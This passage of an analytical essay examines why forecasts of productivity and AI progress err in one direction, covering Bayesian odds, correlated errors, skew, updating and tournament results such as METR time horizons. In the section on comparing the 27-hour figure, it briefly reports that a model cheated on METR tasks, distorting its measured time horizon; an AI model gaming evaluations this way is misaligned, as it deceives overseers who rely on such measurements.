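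Castle and colleagues tested a method that adjusts more quickly, based mainly on average growth over the previous two years. (In the example of a rise from 10 to 14, a plain two-year average would produce errors of 4, 2 and then 0.) Before the pandemic, their method beat the OBR at lead times of more than about five quarters. With data up to 2025 included, the two did about equally well up to ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the new method did increasingly better. They published the method in 2022, so hindsight about the earlier years may have helped them, but it has done better at long lead times since then too.

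In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics changed the historical record itself. It published a new method for estimating hours worked, which the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes. The old estimates implied that in several years full-time employees had, on average, taken less holiday than the legal minimum. Correcting this lowered the number of hours worked and raised growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year. (The OBR calls the new figure "close to double" the old one, but by its own numbers it is two and a half times as high.)

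Productivity growth still slowed after the crisis, but by less than people had thought, and some of the OBR's forecasts now look less optimistic. Growth fell short of the assumed 2.2 percent by 1.8 points a year on the old data and by 1.2 on the new, so a third of the apparent error came from the data. Estimates for shorter periods are even less certain. Before the pandemic, estimates of a year's productivity growth typically changed by about 0.6 points, up or down, within three years, according to IPPR's *Navigating in the fog*. A forecaster who reacted strongly to one bad year would often have been reacting to a measurement error.

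Taken alone, the new average also makes it harder to rule out that growth is still slowing. An average of 1.0 percent would be consistent with growth that fell steadily from 2.5 percent in 2008 to about zero in 2024. More recent figures are evidence against continued slowing, though they cover a short period. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, output per worker grew faster than in 2016–2019 in eight of the 13 sectors that the OBR compares.

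In its latest forecast, from October 2026, the OBR expects productivity to grow by 0.7 percent in 2027 and 1.1 percent in 2031. On the old data, this would be another forecast of a recovery to well above the average since 2010, but on the new data the recovery is to almost the same rate as that average, so the gap between the assumed and actual rates may have closed. The OBR finished the forecast too early to take the revision into account. Output per worker matters more for tax revenue, and the revision only raised its growth since 2010 from 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year.

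The OBR's long run of errors therefore shows that productivity grew more slowly than forecast, and growth rates from before and after 2008 show that productivity growth also slowed. But predicting in 2017 that growth would keep falling would have required other evidence, because a single drop and a forecaster that was slow to adjust were enough to produce the errors. Likewise, a run of underestimates can follow from a speed-up that ended years ago. It supports a forecast of further acceleration only if the errors persist after forecasters have had time to learn the new rate.

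## How much a run of one-sided errors proves

One forecast that is too low may be bad luck, but ten in a row look like strong evidence that something is wrong. If each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are too low is 1 in 1,024. Both assumptions often fail even when progress is steady, so such a run does not make the odds about 1,000 to 1 that progress is accelerating.

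### Rival explanations

Bayes' rule compares how likely the run is under each explanation:

odds after the run = odds before the run × P(run if accelerating) / P(run if not accelerating)

Suppose, for illustration, that if progress is accelerating, the chance that ten out of ten forecasts are underestimates is 0.9. If every forecasting group is unbiased when progress isn't accelerating, the run favours acceleration by 0.9 ÷ (1/1,024), or about 920 to 1.

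Now suppose half of all groups lean conservative, meaning they tend to assume too low a rate. They may be cautious, they may still be learning about an old speed-up, or overestimates may have worse consequences for them than underestimates. If such a group also has a 0.9 chance of producing the run without acceleration, the overall chance without acceleration is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/1,024, or about 0.45. The run then favours acceleration by only 2 to 1.

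| Share of groups that lean conservative | Odds by which the run favours acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| None | 920 to 1 |
| 1% | 90 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 |

Someone who gave acceleration a 20 percent chance beforehand should raise that to 99.6 percent in the first row, but only to 33 percent in the fourth. Nearly all of the remaining 67 percent is the chance that the forecasters were conservative, and less than 0.1 percent is the chance that the errors were luck.

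A longer run adds little evidence for acceleration. If half of all groups are conservative and the 0.9 stays the same, five underestimates in five favour acceleration by 1.9 to 1, and a hundred in a hundred favour it by 2 to 1. More errors help to rule out luck, but a conservative group would have made them too.

Learning about the forecasters is more useful. If the same group has also forecast quantities that grew steadily, and those forecasts were too high about as often as too low, the group is less likely to be biased toward low forecasts. If that lowers the chance of such a bias from 50 to 10 percent, the same ten errors favour acceleration by 10 to 1.

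### Ten errors that count as one

Even unbiased forecasters can produce long runs if their errors are correlated. If n errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair count as about 1.2 independent errors, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

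The formula gives the precision of an average, so the chance of a run has to be calculated separately. If the errors are normally distributed, average zero and have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that all ten are positive is about 23 percent. Dependence therefore cuts the 920 to 1 in the first row of the table to about 4 to 1, even if no forecaster is conservative.

Correlations this high occur in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 to compare the squared error of a random group's average forecast with that of a single forecaster. As the groups grew, the error levelled off at about 80 percent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 percent for inflation, with most of the reduction coming from the first five forecasters. If the errors had been independent, averaging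 20 forecasts would have reduced the squared error to 5 percent of a single forecaster's.

When all pairs of errors are equally correlated, that floor equals the correlation. The survey's 40 or so forecasters therefore count as about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.6 on inflation. Diebold and colleagues link the difference to methods, because simple models of growth are hard to beat, so forecasters tend to agree, while inflation calls for a wider range of models. Clemen and Winkler (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985) had derived upper limits on what dependent sources can add, and called them "remarkably low".

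*Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986), by the same two researchers, contains a run of one-sided errors that proves little. The paper compares four leading models of the US economy over 1971–1982. All four overestimated real growth on average at lead times of both three and four quarters. None of these eight average errors differed significantly from zero. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than eight independent coin tosses landing on the same side, which has a 1 in 128 chance, because the models were all forecasting the same dozen years, including the oil shocks.

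Forecasts that cover overlapping periods also have correlated errors. Suppose a group publishes a five-year forecast every year for ten years. Consecutive forecasts share four of their five years, so if yearly shocks are independent, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6 for forecasts made two years apart and reaches zero at five years apart. The ten errors count as about 2.4 independent errors, which is plausible because the forecasts cover 14 years in total, less than three separate five-year periods.

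Researchers who test forecasting methods on old data face the same problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes every forecast that each technology's history allows, and warns that the errors for a single technology are not independent, because the forecasts overlap. To judge these errors, it runs the same procedure on simulated data, where the forecasts overlap in the same way.

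A single surprise can also affect forecasts that otherwise have little in common. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, they raised scores on many different AI benchmarks. If ten forecasts of those scores were too low because they all missed this development, they count as closer to one independent error than to ten.

### Skewed outcomes

People sometimes average the errors instead of counting how many fall on each side. The average can be positive even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply.

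Suppose a measure has a median of 100 and its logarithm is normally distributed, with about a two-thirds chance that the outcome lies between 50 and 200. The outcome can be several hundred above the median but never more than 100 below it, so the distribution is skewed to the right. A forecaster who knows this distribution could reasonably publish its mode, median or mean, which are three different numbers.

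| Published forecast | Value | Outcomes above it | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode (most likely value) | 62 | 76% | +65 |
| Median | 100 | 50% | +27 |
| Mean | 127 | 36% | 0 |

A median forecast is too low by 27 on average, but it is too low only half the time, so skew cannot explain why all ten median forecasts were too low. Skew can help explain why ten forecasts of the mode were all too low. Even if the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 6 percent, roughly 60 times the chance for median forecasts.

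Forecasters seldom specify which of the three they mean, but some clearly mean the mode. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener built their main scenarios around a "surprise-free projection". According to a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), such a projection could have a probability of much less than 1 in 100 and still be more likely than any of 999 alternatives. They thought the most surprising outcome over several decades would be no surprises at all. If most surprises speed up progress, a surprise-free forecast will usually be too low.

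*How predictable is technological progress?* forecasts the median cost of each technology, partly because the median does not depend on an estimate of the variance. If the median forecast is $1 per unit, with the same spread as in the table, the average cost will be $1.27, so progress will look slower than forecast. But the number of units that a dollar buys also has a median of 1 and a mean of 1.27, so on that measure the same outcomes make progress look faster than forecast. The direction of the average error can therefore depend on which measure is used, while the share of forecasts that underestimated progress is the same for both.

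Skew also affects forecasts of dates. If a breakthrough is equally likely to happen at any moment and takes ten years on average, it has about a 63 percent chance of arriving within ten years. A forecaster who always predicts the average wait will see most breakthroughs come earlier than predicted and a few come much later.

### Probabilities that keep moving the same way

Forecasters also revise the probability of a single event as news comes in, and sometimes every revision goes in the same direction. Many people take this as a sign that the forecaster is updating too slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described being a better reasoner as watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He thought a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk.

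Gregory Lewis quotes this remark and disagrees with it in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. He argues that rationality constrains only the expected value of one's future probability, which must equal today's probability. Mathematicians call this the *martingale condition*. Forecasters who expect their probability to be higher tomorrow on average should raise it now. But the condition allows a high chance of a small rise if a low chance of a large fall balances it.

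In one of his examples, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president. The next piece of news will raise that to 63 percent if it is good for Macron and lower it to 54 percent if it is bad. The possible changes average to zero if good news has a two in three chance, so the forecaster can correctly think the next revision will probably be upward. Over several months, this can produce a long series of small increases.

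Questions with a deadline show the effect even more clearly. A reader's comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagines someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day and asks whether a zero will come up within ten days. The probability starts at 65 percent and falls after each day without a zero, to 61, 57, 52 percent and so on. There is a 35 percent chance that no zero comes up, in which case a perfectly rational forecaster lowers the probability ten times in a row, until it reaches 0 percent. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of ten downward revisions in a row would be only 1 in 1,024.

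Lewis also suggests that forecasts usually drift towards the outcome the forecaster already thinks more likely. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Suppose a rocket launch has a 90 percent chance of going ahead tomorrow and, if it does, a 5 percent chance of ending in an explosion. The probability of an explosion is 4.5 percent today and will most likely rise to 5 percent, even though an explosion remains very unlikely.

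The martingale condition limits how far forecasters can expect their probabilities to move. A forecaster should see at most a 1 in k chance that their probability of an event will ever reach k times its present value. Someone who gives an event a 5 percent chance should think it at most 50 percent likely that their estimate will ever reach 10 percent, and at most 10 percent likely that it will ever reach 50 percent.

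The condition also rules out waiting for expected evidence to arrive before updating on it. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of passing some difficult test by 2030, but is 80 percent sure that the next model will be impressive and would raise the probability to 30 percent if it were. These numbers are inconsistent, because the last two imply a probability of at least 24 percent (0.8 × 30) today. If people predictably become much more confident each time an expected model comes out, Yudkowsky's complaint about them is fair.

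One-directional revisions are weak evidence of a mistake, because good forecasters produce them too, though less often than sluggish ones. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions, since events that a forecaster calls 80 percent likely should happen about 80 percent of the time. The regression that Coibion and Gorodnichenko used on inflation forecasts has a similar advantage, because it depends on average errors rather than the number of upward revisions.

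Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, show little sign of updating too slowly over short periods. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that when a probability rose one day, it tended to fall slightly the next. Only the questions with the most forecasts showed a little momentum, and it disappeared within two days. This doesn't rule out slow learning over several years, which matters more for forecasts of technology.

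Lewis adds a warning for people who feel that events keep proving them right. Suppose the consensus gives ten events a 90 percent chance each, and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99 percent every time will have seen the consensus move towards their view nine times out of ten. But they are the worse forecaster, with an average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) of 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the consensus. Likewise, people who always expect faster progress than everyone else will often seem to have been right before others were, and their record has to include the times when they were wrong.

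### The forecasts people remember

These calculations all assume that whoever chose the forecasts didn't know how they turned out. If 1,024 groups each make ten unbiased and independent forecasts, about one group will underestimate progress every time. Anyone who then writes an article about that group is describing a run that chance alone would be expected to produce.

People are more likely to remember an expert who confidently dismissed a technology just before it succeeded than a forecast that expected steady improvement slightly too soon, because the first makes a better story. Some overestimates, such as flying cars, do become famous, but people rarely bring them up when arguing about whether progress is accelerating. *How predictable is technological progress?* mentions that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of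 about three. Those forecasts overestimated progress as consistently as the IEA's underestimated it for solar power.

How the field was chosen also matters. Technologies picked in hindsight because they changed the world probably exceeded expectations. But picking a field because it has been growing fast can have the opposite effect. Part of that growth may have been luck, and a forecaster who extrapolates all of it will tend to overestimate.

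The remedy is to take a complete list of old forecasts and score all of them. *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge each one, and about 45 percent counted as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the items. Muehlhauser considers several readings of that sentence and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

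According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 percent in any other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

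A list of this kind reveals overestimates much better than underestimates, because a listed invention that never appears counts as an overestimate, while an invention that nobody listed isn't counted. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looked for such omissions. He found that Kahn and Wiener had foreseen fast data processing and even pocket phones, but had missed miniaturisation and computers cheap enough for everyone to own.

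Outside electronics, Kay found mostly overestimates. The forecasters had expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and undersea colonies. He thought that anyone who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials or medicines from 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened, and would have underestimated it in only one large area. Some of the predicted advances did come later. Kay listed effective appetite and weight control among the failures, but drugs now provide it. A historian of computing and a historian of transport could therefore draw opposite conclusions about forecasters from the same list.

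*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and verified 435. The forecasts concerned population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology, and all had lead times of at least ten years. For events that did happen, the forecast date was about as likely to be too early as too late. If forecasters in general leaned heavily towards caution, more of those events should have happened earlier than forecast.

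The same study shows how easily selection can create an apparent lean. It includes 58 forecasts by experts, nearly all from a RAND study of 1964. Only 19 of the predicted events had happened, and they came about six years earlier than forecast on average. Someone who looked only at those 19 would conclude that the experts had badly underestimated progress. But an event that has not happened has no date, so the average leaves out the other 39, which include the experts' most optimistic errors. (Vague wording adds to the difficulty. One forecast gave soldiers a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942.)

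A fair count therefore has to score every forecast on a list fixed in advance, including forecasts of events that never happened. For AI, forecasting tournaments and platforms such as the XPT and Metaculus come closer to this than any collection of famous mistakes, but somebody still chooses the questions. If organisers prefer benchmarks on which they expect rapid progress, even a complete score will describe those benchmarks better than it describes AI as a whole.

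## What the errors of AI forecasts show

Two forecasting tournaments on AI have published results for every question resolved by a given date, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The first began in 2019, when Metaculus opened 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money and lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned the questions, checked where each outcome fell in the range Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, about as many outcomes should fall near the top of the range as near the bottom. Taken together, the 69 forecasts showed no sign of bias.

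That overall result combines errors in both directions. Scores on AI benchmarks rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain that. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark questions would have found a pattern of underestimates, even though the tournament's forecasts were unbiased as a whole.

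The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI itself. Some of the computing questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The results don't show which part of the error was largest. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead, but forecasters give wider ranges when they forecast further ahead, and the scoring rule takes this into account.

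The second tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

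| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (school maths contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts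 were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own subject.

In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend. The median of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it did no better than that rule. These results are weak evidence about the AI forecasts because they pool all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that expects no change at all also matched the individual forecasters, although it would have failed badly on MATH. If the trend rule did as well on the AI questions alone, that would suggest that the forecasters had assumed too low a rate of progress.

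For the three benchmarks, these figures don't show whether forecasters assumed too low a rate of progress or progress accelerated later. The Olympiad result came after the speed-up that Epoch AI links to the reasoning models of 2024, so later acceleration probably explains part of that error. The four outcomes also count as far fewer than four independent surprises, because advances in language models led to all of them.

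### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

An earlier contest covered two of the same benchmarks. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predict what the best scores would be in June 2022. The results appear in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Ajeya Cotra publishes her forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
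| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20 percent on MATH, and Steinhardt expected even less progress than they did.

MATH scores rose about seven times as much as forecast in percentage points. On the logistic curve from the earlier example of test scores, they rose 2.6 units instead of the forecast 0.7, a bit less than four times as much. MMLU scores rose about twice as much as forecast on either scale.

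Both benchmarks were less than a year old, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. They had a reason to assume a low rate for MATH, because the paper introducing it had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. With so little data from before the forecast, nobody can measure the rate gap directly.

The following year, GPT-4 raised the best MMLU score from 68 to 86.4 percent, a smaller gain in points than the year before. On the logistic curve, the gain was 1.0 units in the first year and 1.1 in the second. Correcting for random guessing, which scores 25 percent on MMLU, changes these to 1.4 and 1.2. Progress on MMLU therefore ran at roughly the same pace in both years, and the first forecast was too low mainly because it assumed about half that pace.

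Steinhardt's next forecasts, made in mid-2022, were much better. The July 2023 results fell close to the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He could have got results like these by correcting an assumed rate that was too low or by accounting for a one-time speed-up. If progress had kept accelerating strongly, these forecasts should also have been too low, unless he had allowed for the acceleration. This evidence comes from only one forecaster and two tests.

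AI researchers surveyed about future progress have also erred in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach a range of milestones. Language and programming then advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay, for example, but it could do so within months.

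The error in the 2022 forecasts probably came from underestimating what models could already do. Suppose a researcher thought the essay was three years away and it arrived after six months. If pace alone explained the error, progress would have to have been six times as fast as the researcher assumed. More plausibly, models were already close to writing such essays when the researchers answered, and most of the researchers didn't know it.

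### A survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI progress over the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes, some of which appear below.

| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
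| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, per year | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
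| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, the one for SWE-bench was too high, and those for OSWorld and especially Cybench were too low. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out the strongest models of late 2025, so the true figure may be higher. Respondents also gave too low a chance, 30 percent, that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risks from medium to high, which it did. They expected public concern to grow much more than it did.

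An accurate forecast can contain two errors that cancel out. When the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, but the survey didn't update its reference figures until several weeks later. A respondent who started from 2 percent and predicted 40 was expecting a gain of 38 points in a year. The actual gain after o3 was about 17 points, to about 41 percent, so the forecast was nearly right despite starting too low and assuming too high a rate.

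For Cybench, the best explanation seems to be that forecasters assumed too low a rate of progress. Among the few dozen people who gave reasons for their forecasts, some just wrote that the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking, which is a mistake about what companies would publish rather than about how fast AI would improve.

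The error in the revenue forecast is easier to break down, because Epoch AI later worked out the true starting level. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from its true level. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, with the outdated starting figure accounting for a factor of about 1.36 and the faster growth for a factor of about 1.40. By this calculation, the outdated figure contributed nearly as much to the error as the faster growth did, although Epoch AI attributes most of the error to growth.

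Many respondents wrote that they were extending revenue growth of two to three times a year. If revenue really was growing at that pace in 2024, the part of their error due to growth came from acceleration in 2025, but if it was already growing faster, they assumed too low a rate.

These respondents expected AI to advance quickly, and other groups might well have done worse. Within the survey, though, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

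### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who came third in that survey, is the METR researcher who soon found that her January forecasts for 2026 were too low. Her median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, compared with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. She gave a 20 percent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be more than about 40.

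In notes to her March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra worked out what different past trends would have implied.

| Trend extended from 5 hours | Doubling time | Time horizon after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Cotra's median | about 5.3 months | 24 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She wrote in March that she would have done better to use only the previous year's trend.

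She changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours in its corrected estimate. That result alone was weak evidence of acceleration. In the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a 3.5-month doubling time would have raised the time horizon to about 8 hours, and the old seven-month doubling time would have raised it to a little over 6. The 95 percent confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both. Two rival models released in February and March scored around 6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

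Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either. She pointed out that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

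Under the error identity, the amount of later acceleration one infers depends on which of these outcomes one uses. Cotra assumed a rate of 2.3 doublings a year. The trends for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone imply a rate at the origin of 3.1 to 3.4, so the rate gap is 0.8 to 1.2 doublings. There was also a level gap of 0.2 doublings, because Cotra started from five hours, while GPT-5.2, which came out in December but which METR only listed in February, measured 5.9 hours. The rest of the error is later acceleration.

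| Outcome | Total error (doublings) | Level gap | Rate gap | Later acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 hours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −1.2 to −0.9 |
| 50 hours | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| 100 hours | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

With an outcome of 100 hours, progress accelerated after January. With 27 hours, it slowed down, and Cotra's forecast was nearly perfect.

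### What the 27 hours can be compared with

Cotra forecast the result on METR's existing tasks, but the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take people equally long, the same model will have a shorter time horizon on the new ones.

METR can't settle the matter by going back to the old tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 take people that long. Cheating has also made the measurements less reliable. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

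The human times are uncertain too. In the old suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. (He describes the new frontier as tasks of about a work week, which sounds closer to 40 hours than to 27.)

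*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such uncertainty matters. If all the human times were off by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Such choices can easily produce a difference as large as that between 27 and 50 hours.

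Doubling times are much more robust. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, they changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore more useful here than the 27-hour figure. It corresponds to a tenfold increase per year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* had reported early in 2026 and almost the same as Cotra's figure for 2025.

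At that pace, Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon would have grown to about 50 hours by November 2026. The middle row of the table shows this case, where the rate gap explains nearly the whole error and later acceleration is close to zero. The calculation assumes that progress on the old tasks would have kept the pace measured on the new ones. If it did, Cotra was right that her January forecast was too low, but it would have been too low even if the growth of time horizons did not speed up after January.

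The forecast is hard to call an underestimate when scored against the new tasks. Even if the 27-hour figure keeps growing at the November pace until the end of December, it will reach only about 35 hours, which is inside the range she gave a 60 percent chance.

Another problem with the guess of 100 hours is that people can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces. Cotra suspects that many long tasks are collections of shorter ones. Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need. In his view, a small gain in ability could soon let a model complete tasks that would take one person much longer. Time horizons would then grow faster than exponentially even if the underlying ability did not accelerate.

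### An expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the institute asked respondents to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

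Almost no time had passed, so neither assuming too low a rate of progress nor later acceleration can explain much of this error. Either the experts had misjudged how capable models already were, or the measurement was too coarse. According to a reader's comment, the set contained 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two. The jump from one to five is large, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck can change the score considerably.

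From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

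This error includes a large level gap. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the real level was already about twice the 1.5 hours that the panel started from. METR had also judged that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 3 to 4 hours between mid-February and mid-March. Metavert cites this finding from a report published on 19 May, too late for the panel to use.

The panel probably also assumed too low a growth rate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's old long-run trend. METR's fit for the years since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, even a forecaster who started from 1.5 hours would have predicted about 6 hours.

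For later years, the experts forecast a sharp slowdown instead of a constant rate of progress, much as the demographers expected life expectancy to level off. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours at 80 percent success was 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. Premise 1 is therefore false of these experts, and if the time horizon reaches eight hours in 2027, their error will not show that progress accelerated.

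The latest figures are not enough to determine how far off the forecast for the end of 2026 is. When Metavert read METR's data in October, Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours was still the highest 80 percent value, but only because METR had not published one for any newer model. Across six recent models, the 80 percent value was roughly a tenth to a quarter of the 50 percent value. If the same is true of the new tasks, the 50 percent value of 27 hours would correspond to an 80 percent value of about 3 to 7 hours, a range that includes the panel's forecast.

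### Bio Anchors

Cotra had made a similar error on a much larger scale in 2020. Her Bio Anchors report estimated when AI would match human abilities in general. It started from the computation used to train the best models of the time and assumed constant growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. For the effective compute needed to match humans, the report used a weighted average of five guesses, some based on the human brain and one on all the brains in evolutionary history. It put the date around the 2050s.

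That date is still in the future, so it cannot be tested yet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it about twenty years too late, but this is in comparison with today's forecasts. The model's assumed growth rates can be tested, and in 2025 John Crox checked them against data from 2020 to 2025. The model assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Crox's figures, which come from Epoch AI, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

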